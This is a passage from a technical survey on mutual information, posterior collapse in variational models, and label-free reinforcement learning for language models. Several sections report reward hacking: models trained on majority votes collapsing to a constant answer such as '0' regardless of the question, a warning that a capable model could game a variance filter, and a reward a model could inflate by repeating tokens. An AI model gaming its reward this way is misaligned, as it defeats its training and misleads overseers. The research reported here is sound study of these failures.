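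With a minimum rate of 5 nats, distortion was 4.9 nats lower than with the ordinary ELBO, which is nearly the whole rate, so the decoder evidently used the information. Free bits and the minimum desired rate gave almost the same perplexity for targets from 5 to 50 nats, but free bits failed to reach the higher targets. Pelsmaeker and Aziz recommend the minimum desired rate mainly for convenience, since the user chooses one number with a clear meaning.

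The perplexities are weaker evidence that the latent variable helps. Hiding words during training reduced perplexity to 102.5 with a rate of zero, so most of the improvement over the language model is possible without information in $z$. On larger datasets of Yahoo answers and Yelp reviews, a model with a minimum rate of 5 nats scored 328.1 and 357.5 nats per text, against 328.0 and 358.1 for a language model. Extra encoder updates, He and colleagues' remedy for a lagging encoder, did slightly better at 326.7 and 355.9, but made training about four times slower.

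### Rewarding information directly

Qian and Cheung (2019), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Mutual Information Neural Estimation for Text Generation*, added $\alpha I_{q_\phi}(Y;Z)$ to the ELBO. To estimate it, they trained another network $f(y,z)$ to tell real pairs of sentences and latent values from shuffled ones, using the bound

$$I_{q_\phi}(Y;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,[f(y,z)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\,\big[e^{f(y,z)}\big]$$

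They report less collapse on three text datasets, with language modelling as good as or better than that of earlier methods.

Like the KL weight, the coefficient $\alpha$ expresses a preference rather than setting a target level of mutual information. In the coin example, any positive $\alpha$ pushes mutual information to 1 bit. At $\alpha = 1$, the added term cancels the mutual information inside the KL term, leaving only the penalty on mismatch with the prior. Another weakness is that $I_{q_\phi}$ depends only on the encoder, so the encoder can raise it while the decoder still ignores $z$, even though a decoder that used the information would score better.

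Restricting the decoder makes some of the information it needs available only through the latent variable. Bowman and colleagues, for example, used a decoder that could not see the previous words. The restriction sets a minimum for the mutual information, but that minimum depends on the decoder's structure and the data, so nobody can choose its value. The result is usually a worse model of the text, as it was in their experiment.

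### Measuring the model instead of the encoder

Melis and colleagues also add a mutual-information term, but theirs refers to the model's own posterior. For each data item $y$, training maximises

$$\ln p_\theta(y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(z|y) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The second term, averaged over the data, measures how much the model's output depends on $z$. It is zero if the decoder ignores $z$, whatever the encoder does. The paper calls this divergence the true KL, as opposed to the encoder's KL in the ELBO.

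The two differ when the encoder is overconfident, like the 98.8% encoder above. They can differ even more with the tighter bounds that use several samples of $z$ per example, because there the encoder is used only to propose likely values and need not resemble the posterior.

The posterior in the true KL is impractical to compute, but Bayes' rule turns the divergence into

$$D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(z|y) \,\|\, p(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z|y)}\big[\ln p_\theta(y|z)\big] - \ln p_\theta(y)$$

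Both terms on the right can come from the same samples:

1. Draw $K$ values $z_1, \dots, z_K$ from the encoder.
2. Give each one the weight $w_i = p(z_i)\,p_\theta(y|z_i) / q_\phi(z_i|y)$, which corrects for the encoder's preferences.
3. Estimate $\ln p_\theta(y)$ as the logarithm of the average weight.
4. Estimate the posterior average of $\ln p_\theta(y|z)$ as $\sum_i w_i \ln p_\theta(y|z_i) / \sum_i w_i$.
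5. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

A multi-sample bound needs all these probabilities anyway, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

In the coin example, with a decoder that is right 90% of the time and an encoder that is right 98.8% of the time, the expected estimates are:

| Samples | Estimated KL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 bits |
| 2 | 0.857 bits |
| 16 | 0.65 bits |
| Limit | 0.531 bits |

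The estimate is too high on average, but the error shrinks as the number of samples grows. It shrinks slowly here because the estimate depends on samples of both outcomes, and an overconfident encoder rarely draws the unlikely one.

With a single sample, the weight in step 4 cancels. The estimate becomes $\ln p_\theta(y|z) - \ln w$, which equals $\ln q_\phi(z|y) - \ln p(z)$, and its average is the encoder's KL. The whole objective is then the ELBO plus $\lambda$ times that KL:

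$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|y)}\big[\ln p_\theta(y|z)\big] - (1-\lambda)\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|y) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

This is a KL weight of $\beta = 1 - \lambda$, so the familiar weighted objective already rewards mutual information, but it uses the crudest available estimate.

A second version of the method replaces the true KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with a parameter $\alpha$ that approaches the KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1:

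$$\frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\Big(\ln \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[p_\theta(y|z)^\alpha\big] - \alpha \ln p_\theta(y)\Big)$$

The two logarithms have the same form, so the same kind of estimator works for both, and the errors in the two estimates are more similar. This adds some bias when $\alpha$ isn't close to 1, but it usually worked slightly better in the experiments.

### The 10,000-symbol test

Melis and colleagues first tried the method on data that make collapse as easy as possible. Each data item is one symbol drawn uniformly from 10,000. A decoder can reach the lowest possible loss, $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.210$ nats, either by ignoring $z$ and giving every symbol the same probability or by recovering the symbol exactly from $z$. In theory, the loss should therefore be 9.210 nats at every level of mutual information from zero to 9.210 nats.

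Without the added term, the models fitted the data perfectly and barely used $z$. Adding the term made them use $z$ but fit the data less well, and the fit worsened at an increasing rate as they used more information. Ideal models would show no such trade-off, so it must come from the training method.

Drawing 16 samples instead of one reduced the extra penalty. For continuous latent variables (40 Gaussian dimensions), the improvement was clear but incomplete. For discrete ones (eight variables with ten values each), the result was almost perfect when training used VIMCO, a low-variance gradient estimator. A discrete posterior can settle on a single value, whereas a continuous one must keep some spread if the mutual information is finite. With VIMCO, 64 samples gave much worse results than 16. Using 16 samples for only one of the two terms in the objective lost much of the benefit.

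### The Penn Treebank results

On Penn Treebank sentences, cut off at 35 tokens, the models with the best perplexity had these test scores:

| Latent variables | Hidden units | Samples | Perplexity | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 128 | 1 | 94.6 | 0.000 nats |
| Discrete | 128 | 16 | 92.1 | 0.164 nats |
| Continuous | 128 | 1 | 92.5 | 0.047 nats |
| Continuous | 128 | 16 | 91.7 | 0.131 nats |
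| Discrete | 256 | 1 | 84.7 | 0.001 nats |
| Discrete | 256 | 16 | 83.4 | 0.167 nats |
| Continuous | 256 | 1 | 83.9 | 0.000 nats |
| Continuous | 256 | 16 | 82.8 | 0.140 nats |

With 16 samples, the smaller discrete model went from ignoring $z$ to using 0.164 nats per token, about 3.4 nats for an average sentence of 21 tokens. Its perplexity fell from 94.6 to 92.1, an improvement of only 0.026 nats per token. Doubling the hidden units lowered perplexity by four times as much without using $z$. Unlike Pelsmaeker and Aziz, Melis and colleagues conclude that latent variables did not significantly improve perplexity.

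The table shows only the best perplexity for each setting, which Melis and colleagues argue is a poor way to compare methods. Using $z$ worsens perplexity in practice, so the best score nearly always belongs to a model that hardly uses it. Best scores are therefore little help in choosing a method for someone who needs, say, 10 nats of information in $z$. Melis and colleagues instead trained many models with different settings and plotted the lowest loss achieved at each level of mutual information. A method is better over a range of mutual information if its curve is lower there.

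Sixteen samples need more computation than one, so the researchers also tested the single-sample method with 16 times as many training steps, or with batches 16 times as large. For discrete variables, the single-sample method's best training score at almost zero information then beat the 16-sample method's, but its curve stayed just as steep as before. On validation text, the 16-sample method did better than the single-sample method with either change.

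Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed most of the gains on validation text. Using the same random pattern for every sample of $z$ from one sentence restored the gains. After this change, discrete and continuous variables performed similarly well up to 0.5 nats per token, or about 10.5 nats per sentence.

### A translation model with latent variables

McCarthy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Posterior Collapse with Mutual Information for Improved Variational Neural Machine Translation*, applied an added mutual-information term to translation. Their decoder receives both the source sentence $x$ and a latent variable $z$, which can represent choices that the source leaves open, such as wording:

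$$p_\theta(y|x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

They changed ordinary ELBO training in two ways. They added $I_{q_\phi}(Z;X,Y)$ to the objective with a coefficient of 1, which cancels the mutual-information penalty in the KL term. They also added a second decoder that predicts from $z$ alone which words occur in the translation, regardless of order. Its predictions have a weight of 0.1 in each output probability, and the main decoder's have the rest.

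Without these changes, the mutual information between $z$ and the translation was 0.0000042 on Romanian-English validation text, even with annealing. With them it was 0.31. The average cost per token barely moved, from 3.17 to 3.16. Translation quality in BLEU was:

| Model | Romanian to English | English to Romanian | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | 34.73 | 34.54 | 30.89 | 26.36 |
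| Latent variable, ordinary training | 34.16 | 34.51 | 29.76 | 25.46 |
| Latent variable, both changes | 34.76 | 34.97 | 31.39 | 26.42 |

Ordinary training with a latent variable made translation slightly worse. The two changes reversed this loss and raised scores to at most half a point above those of a model with no latent variable. With the restricted decoder but no mutual-information term, the scores into English were 34.2 from Romanian and 31.1 from German, so adding the term raised them by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

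The gains were larger with noisy data. For Sinhala to English, McCarthy and colleagues added between 1 and 5 million sentence pairs of decreasing quality from the web. As they added more, the standard model fell from 7.6 to 5.1 BLEU, while theirs went from 8.8 to 9.8. On French-to-English Reddit posts, their model scored 28.6 and the standard one 26.7. After also training on French text without translations, their model reached 29.8, and a latent-variable model with ordinary training reached 27.3.

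This term rewards information in $z$, whereas Xu and colleagues' band concerns dependence on the source sentence. All these models trained on pairs. If the figure of 0.31 is in nats per sentence, $z$ supplied less than half a bit, while a source sentence gave Bugliarello and colleagues' systems about 97 bits.

### Pairs, denoising and masking

Translation systems mostly keep their dependence on the input without measuring mutual information. Training on sentence pairs maintains this dependence because ignoring the input raises a model's loss on the pairs. In the two-word example, keeping that loss below 0.152 bits requires the model to be right at least 90% of the time, so its mutual information is at least 0.531 bits. This lower bound applies only to inputs that resemble those in the pairs.

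Denoising makes pairs out of monolingual text, with a corrupted German sentence $\tilde{y}$ as the input and the original $y$ as the output. As with translation pairs, a model that ignores $\tilde{y}$ loses $I(\tilde{Y};Y)$ compared with the best possible model. If the corruption replaces "ja" or "nein" with a random choice between them 20% of the time, the input is still right 90% of the time, and a model that ignores it loses 0.531 bits. The amount of noise therefore determines how much the model gains by using its input. Too much noise leaves nothing to use, but if there is too little, the model can simply copy the input. Since both sides are German, denoising doesn't teach the model which English sentence goes with which German one. It helps translation only if the network processes English input similarly.

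*MacTok* (2026), a method for compressing images into latent codes, uses a related idea against posterior collapse. The encoder receives a partly masked image, and the decoder reconstructs the whole image. According to the paper, this forces the code to carry useful information, but whether it does depends on the decoder. A decoder that can model images by itself still reaches the optimum with an empty code, and masking gives the encoder less information to pass on. Masking may well help with decoders that can't model images by themselves, or change which solution training finds first.

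### Whether using the latent variable helps

Recent methods have made latent variables carry more information, with mixed effects on the tasks they are used for. The method behind Demisse's CIFAR-10 experiment gives the decoder $\mu + \sigma^\lambda \epsilon$ instead of $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\lambda$ is at least 1, but still calculates the KL term from $\sigma$. With $\lambda = 5$, the noise in a dimension with $\sigma = 0.9$ shrinks from 0.9 to 0.59. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, 17 of 30 dimensions were active with ordinary training and all 30 were active at the strongest setting. Reconstructions became sharper at that setting, but new characters generated from the prior became worse because the encoder's samples no longer matched the prior. A milder setting had 29 active dimensions and generated better characters than ordinary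 training did.

Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, instead add a loss for reconstructing the latent value itself, so that different values should lead to different outputs. Unlike earlier methods with this aim, theirs does not restrict the network's architecture. They report that it controls collapse on five image datasets, but this result does not show whether the latent variable is useful for a further task.

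Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, did test further tasks. Their networks predict a representation of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, with a latent variable for what the visible parts leave open and a weight on its KL term. Compared with the same kind of network without a random latent variable, accuracy was:

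| Task | Smaller network, without and with | Larger network, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simple classifier on fixed features | 72.9%, 73.5% | 77.5%, 78.3% |
| ImageNet, training on 1% of the labels | 68.9%, 70.1% | 69.4%, 70.8% |
| Counting objects | 82.2%, 83.1% | 85.6%, 89.4% |
| Identifying species | 43.4%, 43.2% | 48.4%, 44.3% |

These results come from single runs and compare networks with and without a latent variable, so they don't show what level of information is best. The latent variable also makes it possible to produce several different completions of one image, which the original network can't do. The completions varied about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in predictable ones such as sky.

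*UpSkill* (2026) trains language models with a mutual-information reward to make their responses depend on a "skill" variable, so that several attempts at a problem differ systematically. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, in some runs even without a reward for correct answers. Those runs needed a high learning rate and early stopping for both Qwen and Llama models. In other runs the reward did not help, and one Llama model finished well below its starting point.

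## Language models trained on their own agreement

A language model that answers mathematics questions is also a conditional model. The input $x$ is the question, and the output is a response that usually contains reasoning followed by a final answer $a$. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains such a model by sampling several responses to each question, giving a reward of 1 to each response whose final answer matches a reference answer, and making those responses more probable. This requires a reference answer or another automatic check for every question, much as ordinary translation training requires sentence pairs. Label-free methods compute the reward from the model's own responses instead. Some of these rewards have the same weakness as the monolingual objective, because a model can maximise them while ignoring the question.

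### A reward that a constant answer maximises

Majority voting is a simple label-free reward. At each training step:

1. The model writes several responses to a question.
2. The most frequent final answer among them becomes the label.
3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer equals the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. A policy gradient update makes the rewarded responses more probable.

With many responses per question, the average reward is

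$$J = \sum_x q(x) \max_a p_\theta(a|x)$$

A model gets the maximum score of 1 if it always gives the same final answer to the same question. The formula does not compare answers to different questions, so a model that answers "1" to everything scores as well as one that answers every question correctly.

For the translation of "yes" and "no", with equal frequencies, the two objectives compare like this:

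| Behaviour | Marginal likelihood | Majority reward | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | −1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |
| right 90% of the time | −1 bit | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
| tosses a coin | −1 bit | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| always swaps the two words | −1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |
| always produces "ja" | minus infinity | 1 | 0 bits |

Marginal likelihood rules out the model that always produces "ja" but not the one that tosses a coin. Majority voting rules out the coin-tossing model but not the constant one, because the reward depends on how predictable the answer is for each question, not on how often each answer occurs overall.

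Training on majority votes reinforces the model's most common answer to each question. If 60% of the responses to a question end in 12 and 40% in 15, training pushes the model towards always answering 12, whether or not 12 is correct. Accuracy therefore improves at first if the majority answer is correct more often than a single response is.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 responses to each. They trained the model separately on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside them. For each collection, the trained model's peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. On two of the collections, training with majority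 voting did about as well as training with the true answers.

The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. Its peak was about three quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. After 1,200 steps the model responded to every question with a few incoherent tokens and the answer 1. The majority reward had jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The same collapse happened on one of the easier collections after more than two passes through it, and a 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO.

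A model could also earn the full reward by giving each question its own arbitrary answer. Shafayat and colleagues saw something closer to this when they trained on only the 30 problems of one competition. The model soon settled on its answers, and its accuracy stayed high. They attribute this to the reward, which no longer provides a gradient once all the responses to a question agree. In a large collection, the model keeps meeting new questions on which its responses disagree. A table of arbitrary answers would need a new entry for each of these questions, whereas a constant answer covers them all. This is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier point that ignoring the input takes less storage than pairing each question with an arbitrary answer.

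A model can also give a constant answer after sensible reasoning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting. It improved for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps. They print two responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it correctly derived the maximum speed of a wheel as $\tau_0/k$. Both responses gave 0 as the final answer and received the full reward, because all the other responses to the same question also ended in 0.

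The model's reasoning still depended on the question, but its final answer no longer did. A mutual-information estimate over the whole response would therefore have missed the failure. Detecting it would require a separate estimate of the mutual information between the question and the final answer.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting worked only for models that specialised in mathematics. They also tested self-certainty, another label-free reward, which is higher the further a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Training on it led to collapse in every setting they tried. A model can be confident, or agree with itself, without its output depending on the input.

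### When wrong votes do little harm

Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately cannot explain all of the early gains. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which label-free training raised the accuracy of a 64-response majority vote from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only strengthened the leading answer to each question, the majority answers would have stayed the same.

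Their explanation is that all the questions in a batch contribute to one update of the same parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for one model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the update made correct responses more probable on 82% of them.

Whether the wrong labels do harm then depends on whether their errors add up. Suppose a batch has $B$ questions and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have a wrong majority. Let $R$ be the size of the part of the majority-vote update that points away from the verified update, relative to the verified update. Wilson and colleagues prove that

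$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

$s_e$ is the typical size of one question's error, and $s_g$ is the typical size of its verified gradient. $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors of different questions point the same way, and $\rho_g$ measures this for the verified gradients. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$ (close to a value they measured), $R$ falls from 0.22 with 256 questions to 0.04 with 10,000 if the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$). If the errors are as closely aligned as the gradients ($\rho_e = \rho_g$), $R$ falls only from 0.35 to 0.30.

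To test this, they computed the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses, and measured the cosine between each update and the verified one. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and −1 the opposite. They corrected for noise from the choice of questions, which is why an estimate can slightly exceed 1. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base the results included:

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine |
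|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, with random rewards flipped | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, with rewards flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, with more rewards flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.415 |

Across five models, the corrected cosine for majority voting was between 0.997 and 1.013. So at the start of training, majority voting pushes a model in nearly the same direction as the true answers would.

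The comparison covers only questions on which some responses were right and others wrong, because the verified reward has no gradient on the rest. For one model, this left 164 of 256 questions. If a model never answers a question correctly, majority voting can still provide a gradient, but that gradient can only strengthen a wrong answer.

The training runs were also short, and Wilson and colleagues did not continue them for the hundreds of steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse. Before training, a majority vote of 64 responses was right on 74.7% of a standard set of 500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with majority rewards and 84.5% with verified rewards. Errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

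The two results are compatible because a tendency to answer 0 is an error shared by every question, and shared errors do not cancel. The tendency could start on a few questions where 0 happens to win the vote. Since the model uses the same parameters for every question, each win would make 0 more probable on other questions and help it win more votes. This account is plausible, but nobody has measured the feedback during a collapse. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

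### Delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on all their test sets, so they could choose a stopping point with a small labelled sample, such as 1% of DAPO. They also trained on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could select without labels by how often the responses agreed. The model didn't collapse in three passes through these questions, and it did about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Agreement was close to its maximum almost from the start, so a constant answer could add little reward. They note that longer training could still lead to collapse.

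Another method fixes the labels in advance by having the original model vote once on every question. A model that always answers 1 is then no longer optimal, because it earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. But the labels can't improve with the model, and Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model supplied much less of the verified update than fresh votes did.

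Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, keep the labels changing but make them less dependent on the responses they judge. In one version, the label for a question comes from a vote on a paraphrase of it, and vice versa. In another, a teacher model votes, and the teacher is a slowly updated average of the model's own past versions. A third version combines the two. For Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on the MATH collection, accuracy in per cent was:

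| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Vote on a paraphrase | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Vote by a slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three versions trained more stably than majority voting and beat it on the first three tests, but did slightly worse on the fourth. But a model that always answers 1 also gives the same answer to a paraphrase, and a teacher that averages the model's past versions will eventually answer 1 too. The constant answer therefore still maximises the objective, although these methods make it harder to reach.

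The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman and colleagues got majority voting to work for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by first training it on written-out reasoning. Training on the same questions with only the final solutions didn't help. The best results came from training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the reasoning examples.

A different kind of safeguard uses logical relations between questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a whole dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. Giving every example the same label would make the labels perfectly predictable, so the method also penalises logical inconsistencies, such as labelling two different answers to one sum as correct. Simple constraints of this kind were enough in the paper's experiments, but they can only be used where a program can check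 the logical relations between questions.

### Adding the entropy of the answers

Information maximisation addresses the constant answer directly. Let $A$ be the final answer. Majority voting reduces the uncertainty about the answer given the question, $H(A|X)$, which reaches zero when the model always gives the same answer to the same question. A constant answer also has zero entropy over all questions, $H(A)$. Rewarding that entropy as well turns the objective into mutual information:

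$$H(A) - H(A|X) = I(X;A)$$

A constant answer scores zero on this objective.

John Bridle, Anthony Heading and David MacKay proposed this criterion for training classifiers without labels in their 1991 paper *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and "Phantom Targets"*. Both terms are easy to compute for a network that outputs a probability for each class. $H(A|X)$ is the average entropy of the individual outputs, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of their average. The network should assign each input confidently to a class but use all the classes, a combination they called "firm but fair". They warned that the criterion doesn't necessarily produce useful classes. In the translation example, the swapper gets the same score as the correct translator.

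Another problem arises when the true answers are unevenly distributed. Suppose 90% of a set of questions have the answer "yes" and 10% "no". A model that answers all of them correctly has a mutual information of 0.469 bits. A model that consistently answers "yes" to one half of the questions and "no" to the other half has 1 bit, the maximum, but at least 40% of its answers are wrong. Training on mutual information would therefore push a perfect model towards worse answers.

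If someone knows the true frequencies $r(a)$, the objective can use them:

$$-H(A|X) - D_{KL}\big(p(a) \,\|\, r(a)\big)$$

The correct model now scores zero, the maximum, and a model that always answers "yes" scores −0.152 bits. But a model that answers "no" to the wrong tenth of the questions also scores zero, even though it is right only 80% of the time, less often than the model that always answers "yes". Matching the frequencies determines how many questions get each answer, but not which questions.

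Open-ended questions make this harder. A model would maximise $H(A)$ by giving a different answer to each of the 17,398 problems in DAPO, which would score 14.1 bits. A correct model would score less because some problems have the same answer. The frequencies of the true answers are also hard to know in advance. An estimate of $H(A)$ from 16 questions at a time can't exceed 4 bits, for the same reason that picking a source from a list of $N$ can't give more than $\log N$.

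### Template collapse in agents with task rewards

Reasoning can stop depending on the input even when the reward comes from a real task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained as agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting. The tasks included Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), crossing a slippery frozen lake, arithmetic and web shopping. The environment supplied the reward for each task, so a constant answer was not optimal. Yet during training the reasoning often turned into generic text that would have fitted any input. The researchers call this template collapse.

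The reward does not prevent this because it depends on the agent's actions, not its reasoning. An agent that can see the board can choose a good move even if its reasoning does not mention the board. Generic reasoning that happens to precede a good move gets the same reward as reasoning that led to the move.

Template collapse is easy to overlook because researchers commonly monitor the entropy of the output during training. Let $X$ be everything the agent has seen before it reasons and $Z$ the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

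$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)$$

Suppose there are four equally frequent boards and 16 reasoning texts. If the agent picks uniformly from all 16 texts whatever the board, $H(Z|X)$ is 4 bits and the mutual information is zero. If it picks uniformly from four texts unique to each board, both are 2 bits. The total entropy $H(Z)$ is 4 bits in both cases. Monitoring only $H(Z|X)$ would therefore make the agent that ignores the board look healthier.

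Wang and colleagues measure how much the reasoning depends on the prompt by computing the probability of each reasoning text under every prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts that are most probable under their own prompt. If the reasoning ignores the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1.56% with 64 prompts. They also use a continuous score, essentially the list-based estimate of mutual information from the translation experiments, calculated per token.

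In their runs, this dependence fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, and the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information was therefore the better warning sign, though its correlation with success was moderate. Part of that correlation may come from a filter that raised both mutual information and success, which was stronger in some runs than in others.

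#### Signal and noise

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a weak reward signal. The update for a prompt compares the rewards of several attempts at it. If all the attempts get nearly the same reward, there is little to learn from the comparison, and they prove that the task gradient is bounded by the spread of the rewards:

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

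Training also includes two regularisation terms, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Their combined gradient was about the same size for every prompt, so regularisation dominates the update when the rewards hardly vary. In the paper's account, this erases the differences between prompts.

One experiment tested the role of reward variance by training four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and mutual-information scores were 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73. This is good evidence that low reward variance reduces dependence on the prompt.

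The role of regularisation is less clear. A KL penalty works against dependence on the input if it pulls the model towards one distribution $\zeta(y)$ for every prompt. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) uses the fact that

$$I(X;Y) = \min_\zeta \sum_x q(x)\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x) \,\|\, \zeta(y)\big)$$

so a penalty of this kind, with the best choice of $\zeta$, is a penalty on mutual information. But the usual reference model reads the prompt too, so staying close to it doesn't require ignoring the prompt. The entropy bonus fits the explanation better, since the distribution with the highest entropy is the same for every prompt. Even so, when Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the two terms, entropy changed more than mutual information did. If regularisation were the main cause, weakening it should have restored more of the dependence.

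#### Filtering out uninformative prompts

Their remedy is to update only on prompts whose rewards vary. At each step they rank the prompts by reward variance and keep the top ones until these account for a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, only the first two remain. For Qwen2.5-3B, the highest success rates during training were:

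| Task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| Frozen lake | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| Mathematics questions | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Average | 67.6% | 74.5% |

The average also rose for every other model and training algorithm they tried, by 0.8 to 5.5 points for text models on the four tasks. Some individual results got worse, including a 3-point drop on the frozen lake with one algorithm. Because fewer prompts reached the update, each training step took 26% to 41% less time in a comparison on Sokoban. The filter no longer improved results when the lake was so slippery that rewards varied mostly by chance. Wang and colleagues also warn that a capable model could game the filter by making its rewards vary more.

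Mutual information is only monitored here. The training neither rewards it nor keeps it above a minimum, and success can rise while it falls. Another Sokoban comparison kept all the prompts but only the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. The success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

### Rewarding dependence on an image

Models that answer questions about images can also ignore the image. They can often guess the answer from the wording of the question or continue from their own text, just as an autoregressive translation model can continue a German sentence without using the English source. *MIRL* (2026), which uses mutual information to guide reinforcement learning for such models, cites earlier work that calls this "conditioning dilution" and that counters it during generation by penalising tokens that depend little on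 the image.

Training can reward the dependence instead. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares the model's predictions for an image $v$ with its predictions for a damaged copy $v'$, and adds a reward for the divergence between them:

$$D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(y|x,v) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x,v')\big)$$

To make the copy, the method divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blacks out each one with a fixed probability. Noise on individual pixels worked less well, because the content usually remained recognisable even at high noise levels.

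This divergence resembles mutual information, but a model can raise it without using more information from the image. Suppose the answer is "red" or "blue", and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 with the real image and 0.5 with the damaged one. The divergence is 0.531 bits. If training pushes the probability of "red" for the damaged image down to 0.001, the divergence rises to 8.5 bits, even though the model's answers to real images haven't changed. Mutual information could not exceed 1 bit here. It compares each prediction with the average of all the predictions, which the model can't change independently of them.

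*CPPO* (2026) adds a second altered copy of the image that keeps the relevant information. Its loss pulls the predictions for this copy towards those for the original image and pushes the predictions for the damaged copy away. The loss applies only to tokens that depend on what the image shows. The added copy discourages the model from reacting to every change, whether or not it is relevant. It doesn't stop the model from making its predictions for damaged images extreme just to lower the loss, though if the loss has the usual contrastive form, the incentive to do so fades once the two copies are easy to tell apart.

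A reward for mutual information can also grow with the length of a response. *UpSkill*, which makes responses depend on a skill variable $z$ with $N$ possible values, adds up a score for each token:

$$\sum_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})}$$

The average in the denominator gives every skill the same weight at every token, even after earlier tokens have shown which skill is in use. Suppose there are two skills, and the model writes "a" ten times for one and "b" ten times for the other. The response contains 1 bit of information about the skill, all of it in the first token. The formula counts 1 bit for each token, or 10 bits in total, so a model could increase its reward by repeating the same signal. Scoring the whole response at once, and averaging over complete responses, would limit the reward to 1 bit.

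## When the output depends on the input in the wrong way

A wrong translation can depend on its source just as strongly as a correct one. In the two-word example, the model that always swaps "yes" and "no" has 1 bit of mutual information between source and translation, the same as the correct translator. With more sentences, the number of wrong translators that match the correct one's mutual information grows very quickly.

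### How many pairings score the same

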